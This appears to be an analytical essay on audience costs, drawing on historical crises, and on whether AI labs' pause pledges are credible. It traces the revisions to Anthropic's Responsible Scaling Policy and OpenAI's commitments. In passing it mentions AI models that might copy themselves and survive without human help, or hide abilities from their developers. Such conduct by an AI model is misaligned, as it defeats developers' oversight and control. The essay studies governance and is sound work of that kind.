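The Suez crisis of 1956 came closest to a direct test. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt. They then demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along the canal, and threatened to use whatever force was necessary. Egypt refused. British and French forces bombed its airfields and landed at the northern end of the canal, but stopped within days under American financial pressure. Polls tracked what the British public thought:

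| Date in 1956 | Subject of the poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August | What to do if negotiations failed | 47% for economic and political action, 33% for military action |
| September | Giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops | 49% against, 34% in favor |
| November 1–2 | The military action | 44% thought it wrong, 37% approved |
| November 10–11 | How Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation | 53% approved |
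| December | The cease-fire | 53% thought it right, 34% wanted the operation to have continued |

The public had not wanted the ultimatum and was content to see Eden abandon it. The opposition attacked him for using force and for misleading Parliament, and the few Conservatives who complained about the withdrawal had favored a hard line from the start. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

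The American public did punish President Jimmy Carter over the hostages that Iranian students seized at the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. Carter warned in April 1980 that military action might be the only step left, then sent a rescue mission that failed. By June, 74% of Americans rated his handling of the crisis negatively. But 58% already wanted stronger action in January, three months before the threat. Snyder and Borghard found no complaints that Carter had done less than he said he would. They note that no pollster asked about this, so the lack of complaints is weaker evidence than the British figures on Suez.

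The Cuban missile crisis gives the theory more support. In September 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned that it had, he told his advisers he should have said "that we don't care", because doing nothing after a warning would increase the risks. Snyder and Borghard accept that Kennedy worried about failing to carry out a threat, but they regard this as a secondary pressure because 70% of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before the public knew about the missiles.

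Snyder and Borghard reach a similar verdict on India's border war with China in 1962. They argue that Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was the aggressor, and that Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, wanted a hard line himself. Some historians conclude instead that Nehru had trapped himself by publishing his uncompromising letters to Beijing, and he is supposed to have said privately that he would lose office if he gave up territory.

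The Suez result is the most worrying for a pause pledge. Eden's voters had never wanted him to fight, so they forgave him for stopping. A lab's investors may never have wanted it to pause, and they would have the same reason to forgive it for continuing development. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that disagreed with a threat punished its leader for dropping it.

Snyder and Borghard's findings are limited in scope because they studied threats made during a crisis and deliberately left out promises and commitments made well in advance. The United States was also involved in 54 of the crises they surveyed, more than twice as many as any other democracy. It could often get its way through military power, which would hide any extra effect of its leaders' public statements.

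*Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) examined longer-lasting commitments. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian, argued that Kennedy did not feel bound to do whatever it took to prevent South Vietnam's defeat, despite his strong public statements. Bronwyn Lewis argued that President Richard Nixon, who had also vowed to preserve South Vietnam, really wanted a decent interval between the American departure and South Vietnam's collapse. The commentators mostly agreed that audience costs explained little. One of them, Richard Betts, was only half convinced that either president had been ready to accept defeat. Others thought domestic politics had constrained both men in ways broader than a penalty for breaking their word.

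### How leaders leave themselves a way out

One reason for the lack of punished bluffs is that leaders seldom make a threat clear enough to break. Snyder and Borghard cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threats that created a new commitment. Leaders typically left the time, place and nature of their response vague. American policy in the 1950s, for instance, was to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing".

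Vagueness also helps after a threat fails. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, observed that the administration had only said it would act, and that a blockade and close surveillance might count as acting. Snyder and Diesing collected other ways to avoid carrying out a threat, such as claiming that the opponent had done something slightly different from what the threat covered, or promising to respond later.

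A lab could use most of these. It could decide that a model had come close to a capability threshold without crossing it, or that a new monitoring system was the safeguard it had promised. An outsider would struggle to prove otherwise if the policy was written in general terms, so a vague pledge has a low audience cost even if the audience cares a great deal about honesty.

### The selection problem

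The political scientist Kenneth Schultz gave the main reply to this historical evidence in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). If leaders are punished for backing down, they will avoid threats they don't mean to carry out. The harsher the punishment, the less often anyone will see it happen. Historians who study called bluffs are therefore looking at the leaders who had least to fear from being caught bluffing.

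Suppose a leader who bluffs has an even chance of success, gains 1 if the bluff works, and suffers an audience cost of *a* if it fails. Bluffing is worthwhile on average only if *a* is less than 1. If four leaders would face audience costs of 0.2, 0.6, 1.5 and 3, the average is 1.325, but only the first two will bluff. A historian who studied their failed bluffs would find an average cost of 0.4, less than a third of the true figure. The other two leaders would threaten only when they meant it, so an adversary should believe them, and their audiences would never have an empty threat to punish.

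Schultz's argument means that Eden's easy escape is weak evidence against the theory, because it shows that his own audience cost was small but reveals little about leaders who were too afraid to bluff. But the argument also makes the theory very hard to test by looking at what happened to leaders. If audience costs are large, few leaders will be punished for bluffing because few will bluff, and if there are no audience costs, none will be punished, so a count of punished leaders can't reliably distinguish large audience costs from none.

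Snyder and Borghard think Schultz's reply goes too far. A threat ties a leader's hands only if the leader might have to back down, and leaders sometimes do, so researchers can study the consequences. Leaders may also avoid empty threats because bluffing is bad policy, without considering voters at all.

Other kinds of evidence avoid the problem. Tomz randomly assigned which respondents read about an empty threat, so cautious presidents' avoidance of such threats could not skew his results. Letters and minutes can show whether a leader feared punishment for backing down, or whether an adversary expected that punishment, even when the leader carried out the threat. This is why Schultz himself recommended tracing the decisions in individual crises.

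Selection affects labs in the same way. A lab that expects its staff to revolt over a broken pledge will either keep the pledge or word it loosely. The reaction to Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause is therefore evidence about Anthropic's audience, but it is poor evidence about the audience of a lab that has never dared to drop one.

### Do democracies make better threats?

If Fearon was right that democracies send clearer signals, their threats should succeed more often. Researchers have tested this in many statistical studies, using a country's democracy score as a proxy for audience costs, which nobody can measure directly.

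In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) reexamined the data behind the most prominent of these studies and found few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. Many entries were military disputes in which neither side had demanded anything. Such disputes might show that democracies do well in conflicts, but not that their threats work. They then examined a dataset of about 200 threats, made between 1918 and 2001, that demanded some change in the target's behavior, and found that democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states.

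Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret. Democracies might get their way because they choose their targets more carefully, or because their open debates reveal whether the country is united. A negative result is ambiguous too, since dictators can face audiences of their own. Slantchev illustrates this with an example from Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). In 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute over Morocco. When Germany settled for less than its public expected, the government suffered heavy political damage, although it was not a democracy.

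If only voters could impose audience costs, the theory would not apply to AI labs, whose leaders are not elected. The German case suggests that an angry and well-informed group can impose them too.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), by Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco, gives the theory its best statistical support. They estimated each country's audience costs from its pattern of disputes instead of using democracy scores. They find that a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because it can rely on those costs to make its opponent back down. But higher costs also discourage other countries from challenging it, and they calculate that larger costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful. Democracy only partly explained high costs. A free press, rules for appointing and removing leaders, and a history of rivalry also mattered.

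However, these estimates only show how large audience costs would have to be if states behaved as the model assumes, which is weaker evidence than observing an audience punish someone. Still, the finding about a free press fits the rest of this literature, because people cannot punish a breach they never hear about. Journalists can usually tell whether an army has moved, but they have a much harder time learning what a lab is training.

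### Broken promises of restraint

Nearly all research on audience costs concerns leaders who threaten to fight and then don't. A lab that breaks a pause pledge does the opposite, since it promises to hold back and then goes ahead. The nearest equivalent is a president who promises to stay out of a war and then enters it. Levy and colleagues tested this in a 2015 survey experiment and called it "backing in", as opposed to "backing out" of a threat. The president lost support in both cases, but lost less by backing in, partly because respondents treated new information differently in the two situations.

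*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. Respondents again punished a president who backed out of a threat, but they were no less supportive of a president who entered a war after promising to stay out than of one who had been consistent. A pause pledge depends on the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint, which appeared only in the first experiment and was smaller there than the penalty for an empty threat. Two experiments can't settle the question, and people's views on foreign wars may have changed between them.

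Researchers have paid much less attention to assurances than to threats. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) observe that assurances have only recently begun to get the attention they deserve. A threat needs an assurance to work, because a target has no reason to comply if it expects to suffer anyway. Patell and Guest cite that paper for the finding that a reputation for restraint makes an assurance more believable. They also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

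Takei's result is a reason not to dismiss public pledges of restraint, but it has to be weighed against the failed replication and Patell and Guest's own doubts about American voters.

### What a good excuse is worth

In work published in 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz used surveys to test how much an explanation helps leaders who break their word. Snyder and Borghard describe an early version, in which respondents judged an American president who had made a threat and not followed through. The president's control over information early in the crisis mattered most. If the president could point to new information that made backing down prudent, audience costs would "shrink dramatically".

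This can be rational. Circumstances change, and an audience that punished every reversal would encourage leaders to persist with bad decisions. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. Few people would have wanted it to maintain the threat for the sake of consistency.

A lab that wants to break a pause pledge, though, has many good excuses. It can say that a rival has caught up, that its tests overstated the danger, or that it has found a better safeguard than a pause. Some of these claims will be true. The lab also controls the relevant information more than a president does, because no opposition party has access to its test results.

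In the earlier example, the lab would gain 1 by racing and lose 1.2 by openly rewriting its pledge, so it would keep its promise, but only narrowly. An excuse that cut the penalty by a sixth, to 1, would let the lab break even by rewriting, and one that halved the penalty to 0.6 would leave it 0.4 ahead. A rival should therefore lower its estimate of the lab's embarrassment to allow for whatever excuse it expects the lab to have at the time. In a close race, the lab will nearly always be able to point to somebody else's progress as an excuse.

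A pledge can deal with this in advance by stating which new facts would release the lab from it and who decides whether they are true. An excuse that isn't on the list would then be less persuasive. The experiments on excuses offer some support for this, since they suggest that audiences listen to reasons, but none of them tested a leader who used an excuse after ruling it out.

### Whether the other side takes notice

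For a pledge to restrain a race, the rival has to believe that the audience would punish a breach. In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*, Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises between 1875 and 1962 in which at least one of the powers was a democracy and war was avoided. He argued that democratic leaders generally avoided public commitments they could not back out of, and that when they did make strong public statements, their opponents did not conclude that they could no longer back down. In 1911, for example, the British minister David Lloyd George warned Germany over Morocco in a speech. Trachtenberg thinks the speech worked because it showed the Germans that Britain was willing to fight, not because it made retreat politically impossible for British leaders.

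Slantchev objects that these two claims are hard to reconcile. If leaders avoid public commitments for fear of being trapped, then breaking them must harm the leaders, and opponents would be foolish to ignore such commitments. He finds the evidence that leaders avoid these commitments more convincing than the evidence that opponents disregard them. He also notes that Trachtenberg relied on a Russian ambassador's lack of concern about British opinion in the 1870s without showing what the government in St Petersburg thought.

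Snyder and Borghard's cases support Trachtenberg on this point. They found no sign that Nasser considered what the British public would do to Eden for backing down. Nasser was impressed instead by film of a huge antiwar rally in London, which persuaded him to cancel plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba even though his own foreign minister told him they would cause a political explosion in the United States. Iran's leaders knew that Carter could lose the 1980 election over the hostages, but still would not release them in response to his threats.

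Nasser's reaction fits a different theory, defended by Schultz, that a democracy's threat is believable when the opposition party supports the policy, because the target can then see that the country is united. In this account, what people want matters more than what their leader has promised. A rival lab could apply the same test by asking whether the other lab's staff, board and main investors would favor a pause if there were no pledge. It may be able to judge this quite well, since researchers move between labs and talk to one another, whereas Khrushchev consulted no experts on the United States. A Chinese lab assessing an American one would have less information.

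A rival can reasonably expect some disapproval when a lab breaks its word, because survey respondents have repeatedly punished inconsistency. The rival has much less reason to rely on that disapproval, because a good excuse can reduce it and there may be little of it when the broken promise was one of restraint. There are also few documented cases of an adversary changing its behavior because it expected an audience to punish a leader. A careful competitor would therefore give a public pledge some credit, but if it needs to be 75% sure before it pauses, it will want other kinds of evidence.

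## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published a conditional pledge to pause in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. This is the closest case to a direct test of whether a lab suffers consequences for backing out, because the pledge was prominent and the company withdrew it openly. However, Anthropic changed in many other ways over the same period, which makes the effects of the withdrawal hard to isolate.

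### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first RSP sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic (2023) modeled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level required one set of safeguards for releasing a model and another, mainly security against theft, for training or keeping one. Anthropic placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

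Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable by any route, including better algorithms and more computing power.

The company also explained how a pause would start. It would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) rose fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to give a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level.

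If a model triggered a test before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if the test turned out to be too cautious, but only after writing a better one and updating the policy. Otherwise training would stay stopped until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

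Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Customers would keep their existing models during a pause. A cash reserve makes a pledge more believable by reducing *g*, the gain from racing, because a company with savings loses less by pausing than one that needs a new model to pay its bills. Savings are also harder to fake than good intentions, but Anthropic named no amount, so a rival could not have checked whether it was keeping this promise.

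The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, with a commitment to consult governments first. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote on how to judge a model's danger, Anthropic wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

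The right to revise the policy was much broader, since the board could already approve any change. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental but warned that the policy "can and likely will be amended over time".

### Loosening the text, 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, in October 2024, gave the company more discretion over the trigger. Anthropic now required a general argument that a model was far enough below the thresholds, instead of tests fixed in advance. It doubled the maximum interval between full assessments to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. The ability to self-replicate, which had automatically required stronger safeguards, became a "checkpoint" that prompted further investigation.

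Some of these changes were sensible. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had crowded out better testing, and that nobody yet knew how to measure a sixfold buffer with confidence. But Schelling advised leaving as little room for discretion in a commitment as possible, and a rival reading the new version would have found it harder to tell what counted as a breach.

At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had not met every requirement in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for disclosing them. But it responded to the late tests partly by allowing more time between tests, and one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

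Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out. In 2023, Anthropic had refused to accept a reckless competitor as an excuse for relaxing its own standards. Under the wording of version 2.2, if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

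Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the threats it had in mind mostly did not depend on theft. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

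Version 2.2 still included the promise to pause. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic did not yet have it, the company would pause training on any model of equal or greater capability. Anthropic expected interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, to make a pause unnecessary in most cases. In the governance section, it promised to write procedures for a pause, rehearse them and warn "internal stakeholders" that one might happen, but the section had no equivalent of the 2023 promise about finances.

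### The rewrite of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole RSP with version 3.0. Earlier versions described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped this language and the safeguards reserved for higher levels of capability. The ASL-3 protections already in place remained.

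| Version | Promise about pausing | What would release Anthropic from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities | An extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Pause training until the required security is in place | A rival crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay in two situations that depend on what rivals do | The situation no longer applying |
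| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same, and "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | Nothing needed in the other cases, since Anthropic promises only to consider a pause |

Anthropic turned much of what it had promised to do alone into recommendations for the whole industry. The most important is security against theft by governments, which is Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organization RAND. Anthropic says that a developer whose models can automate AI research would probably need this level of security. It uses the recommendations to guide its own plans and its lobbying, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

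The company also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as "not hard commitments". It said it would try not to weaken a goal merely because it had failed to meet it. It has met several. By April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months before the target date, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A rival can infer from this that Anthropic does the safety work it announces, but can infer much less about whether Anthropic would give up a lead, because neither goal required the company to stop anything.

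The third replacement was a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and the company must explain why the benefits justify the danger. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals would pose anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, argues point by point that the chance of serious harm from misaligned models is low. It also lists ways the analysis could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

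Under this system, Anthropic could conclude that the risk from the whole industry was unacceptably high, publish that conclusion and carry on. Before February 2026, it would have had to stop after reaching the same conclusion, unless it used the escape clause.

Readers soon asked whether the new text prevented Anthropic from pausing in situations the text did not list. In April the company answered with version 3.1, which added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic called this a clarification. Rivals have little reason to rely on it, since nobody could ever show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause. Anthropic released three more versions by July, and still listed version 3.4 as the latest when it updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

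### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make matters worse. The old policy had required the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. Anthropic feared that it would stop while less careful labs went ahead. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In the two-lab game, a reciprocating lab that expects its rival to race is right not to pause. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that rivals might race, and it promised to pause anyway. By the time it withdrew the promise, it had changed its estimates of how likely they were to race and how much it would lose by pausing.

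A second argument was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would require expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund list this among the company's justifications, and an announcement two weeks before the rewrite supports it. On February 10, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgments than the company would like.

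Crossing that threshold would not necessarily have meant a pause. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. The next threshold up required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by governments. Karnofsky argued that even ASL-3 had taken a great deal of effort and that no one could yet reach the strongest level on RAND's scale. The timing is therefore consistent with Anthropic removing the rule either because it was distorting the company's judgment or because it was about to become hard to follow.

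Anthropic could have left the pledge in place and used the escape clause when a pause was due. Williams and Freund think this would have been worse than openly withdrawing a promise it would not have kept, because the company would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

### Whether the pledge was ever binding

Critics of the withdrawal complain that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. They can argue this without showing that Anthropic violated its own rules, which would be hard to show because the rules allowed Anthropic to revise them.

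Anthropic's wording encouraged people to read the commitment both as binding and as open to revision. In 2023, the company called its ASL-3 commitments "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two, but said in the same document that the framework would evolve. Like most internal rules, a constraint can bind a company's engineers while leaving its board free to abolish it, but a reader looking for a promise to outsiders could easily have missed the difference. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way. They also report continuing disagreement about how strong it was. Karnofsky describes the old commitments to pause as "implied", while others think the company now understates them.

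The critics have a better case on the size of the change. Anthropic had said it expected most updates to be incremental, such as new safety levels or modified tests. Removing the pledge at the center of the policy was not incremental. The 2023 text permitted it, but readers of that text had reason to expect smaller changes.

Williams and Freund had other objections to the new policy, though they ended up more positive about it than they began. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments or other labs to act. In their view, a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends a release would not have the same effect. They also thought Anthropic could have kept more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. Finally, they argued that if the real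 obstacle is that no lab can stop alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

The two critics, both well informed, were hostile at first but largely accepted Anthropic's reasons after considering them. Their change of mind is evidence about audience costs. It fits the experiments on excuses and goes a little beyond them, because Anthropic had come close to ruling out this excuse in 2023. However, when it gave those reasons, the company had already accepted a similar excuse in its own policy for more than a year.

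### Evidence from each audience

The size of *r*, the cost of rewriting a pledge, depends on who objected and what they could do about it.

Anthropic's staff were well placed to object because the company does not impose contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Staff can also report violations of the RSP anonymously, but this does not help them oppose a rewrite, because changing the policy by the proper procedure does not violate it. The remaining option for staff who object is to resign, preferably in public.

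Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in September 2026. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his post received 159 million views, according to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*. One employee can evidently draw a lot of attention to a lab. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, attribute the resignation to Coxon's fear that AI could cause human extinction, and it came more than six months after the rewrite. The resignation belongs in *r* only if Coxon would have stayed had Anthropic kept its pledge, and neither account establishes that.

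The best argument that recruitment matters comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of the company's recruits had joined because of some "responsible or positive practice". He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a lab gains staff by making promises and should lose some by withdrawing them. But Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, and he does not say that the pause pledge was one of the practices that attracted people. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to compare how many candidates accepted Anthropic's offers before and after February 2026, and ask those who refused why they did.

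Amodei says that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. The pause pledge was an odd thing for them to value, since keeping it would have delayed the product they were paying for, but some may have seen it as a sign that the company was careful in general. Measuring a penalty from customers would require finding contracts that Anthropic lost because of the rewrite rather than because of price or quality.

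Investors had a clearer opportunity to react. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The offering went ahead although the Center for AI Safety had led a public statement the day before criticizing the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have since signed the statement (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). It might count as a penalty from scientists, but it was about the danger of Anthropic's work in general.

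Regulators had less reason to act. Williams and Freund say that company safety frameworks, the first of which was Anthropic's, provided a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic uses a separate document to meet its legal duties, so it can rewrite the RSP without changing anything a regulator can enforce. Williams and Freund thought regulators might have intervened if Anthropic had released a dangerous model in defiance of the old pledge. Anthropic avoided that confrontation by withdrawing the pledge first.

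Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026, and Williams and Freund worried that some would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. A rival's policy becoming weaker after February wouldn't be enough to prove them right, because other labs faced the same commercial pressure and might have weakened their policies anyway. Such a response would hurt Anthropic only if it wanted its rivals to be more careful, which it says it does.

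A penalty may also be small because the people who object have no better alternative. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds some of the company's conduct deeply disappointing but credits it with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifice. Mowshowitz writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". A researcher who agrees might be angry that Anthropic withdrew its pledge but stay anyway, because leaving for a less careful lab would make no sense.

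### What commercial success can show

The share sale does not show that the withdrawal cost Anthropic nothing, because nobody knows how the company would have done if it had kept its pledge. Anthropic was growing very quickly in a booming industry, so its valuation could have been enormous even if the withdrawal had reduced it substantially. If the rewrite had lowered the company's value by 1%, the loss would have been about $15 billion, and nobody could have separated it from everything else that affected the price.

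The buyers of shares in November were not the people to whom Anthropic had made its promise in 2023. They knew, or could have known, that Anthropic had withdrawn it. Anyone who thought the company had become untrustworthy could decline to buy, so the price would mostly reflect the views of people who did not mind the withdrawal.

Some investors probably preferred Anthropic without the pledge, since a pause would have cost them money. Suppose the withdrawal raised the company's value by 3% because investors no longer feared a pause, and lowered it by 1% because some good researchers went elsewhere. Losing those researchers would be a real penalty, but the company would still be worth 2% more. The net effect matters more than its parts to a rival deciding whether to believe the next pledge, because a lab that gains on balance from breaking its word has no financial reason to keep it.

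Much of the harm to Anthropic may also come later. If the withdrawal made the company's promises less believable, it will suffer when it needs a rival to believe one, and its 2026 revenue doesn't measure that harm.

### Estimating the cost of rewriting

Anthropic's decision shows that it expected *r* to be less than *g*. The timing allows a tighter estimate of the *r* it expected, because Anthropic acted before it had to pause, when it could still hope that it would never have to.

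Suppose there was a 30% chance that the old policy would soon have required a pause, and that pausing would have meant a loss of 1 for Anthropic. Suppose also that rewriting the policy at that point instead would have meant a loss of 0.8, because everyone would have seen the company escape an actual pause. The expected loss from waiting would then have been 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. Rewriting in February made sense only if the loss from doing so early was less than 0.24.

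The numbers are invented, but the reasoning suggests that Anthropic expected a mild reaction. A lab might face a stronger one if it withdrew a pledge on the day its test results required it to pause. In this example the later penalty is more than three times as large, though still too small to make the lab pause. The estimate also leaves out any benefit Anthropic saw in being honest about a promise it no longer expected to keep. If that benefit was worth 0.2 to the company, it would have accepted an early penalty of up to 0.44.

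The early withdrawal is a reason to doubt pledges whose trigger is years away. A lab that has reserved the right to revise its pledge can choose when to do so, and will naturally choose a time when revising will do it little harm. To prevent this, the pledge's audience would have to react to a revision as strongly as to a breach, before any danger has appeared.

How much credibility Anthropic lost with its rivals depends on how they had read the original text. The careful competitor, who allowed for a rewrite, put *p* at 0.72 and raced from the start. A more trusting competitor, who took "binding" literally and ignored the right to revise the text, would have put *p* at 0.9, which is high enough for a reciprocating lab to pause.

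Now suppose that after February 2026 both competitors put the chance of a new pledge surviving at one in two, and so estimate *p* at 0.45. Anthropic would have lost the chance of a joint pause with the trusting competitor, which would have been worth 3 to it instead of the 1 it gets when both race. It would have lost nothing with the careful competitor, which never believed the pledge enough to act on it. Like the careful competitor, Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, which is partly why the withdrawal worried them less than it worried others.

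Anthropic can still pause without having promised to. In November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same month, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, "we would stop". A rival that has watched the RSP change will want to know how long such a statement will last. If the rival still thinks there is a 90% chance that Anthropic means what it says, it would need to be at least 83% sure that no one will rewrite the promise before it matters.

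## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because keeping it might have meant stopping alone. A lab can avoid that problem by making its pledge depend on what its rivals do. The strictest version is a competitor-contingent commitment, under which the lab pauses only while relevant rivals do the same.

Labs have tried several kinds of condition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to building artificial general intelligence. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival is careless. Anthropic promises to match careful rivals in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the same promises at the same time.

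| Text | Condition | Who judges it | Evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A safety-minded project is close to building AGI first | Nobody named | A forecast of the project's success | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
| Preparedness Framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Confirmation that the risks have changed | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |
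| RSP Appendix A | Anthropic is well ahead, or all its close rivals are careful | Anthropic | "Clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals | Anthropic delays until its safeguards are good enough |
| Seoul commitments | A model's risks exceed the company's own threshold, whatever rivals do | Each company | Its own assessments, with some outside input | It does not develop or deploy the model if it cannot reduce the risks |

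### Conditions that stop a lab

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

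Most clauses about rivals treat a competitor's lead as a reason to keep going, but OpenAI promised to stop competing if a safety-conscious rival was ahead. A leading lab that believed this promise could slow down near the end without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. Two labs could even make the same promise to each other without both stopping, since only one of them can be ahead. But they would have to agree on which lab was ahead and that it was safety-conscious. OpenAI would have been judging a rival's values when it had the most to lose from a favorable judgment.

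OpenAI repeated its 2018 promise to step aside in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), listing it with a cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The cap made the promise a little easier to believe, because investors with limited returns lose less when a company steps aside. OpenAI has since abandoned the cap. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the company's new principles, published in April 2026, do not mention stepping aside. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it does not say what would trigger this or offer to step aside. *Our Principles* promises that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. A rival could hardly rely on the 2018 promise now, even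 if OpenAI never formally repealed it.

Two of the three scenarios in Anthropic's Appendix A apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to develop such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until, as far as it can tell, its overall precautions at least match those of these competitors.

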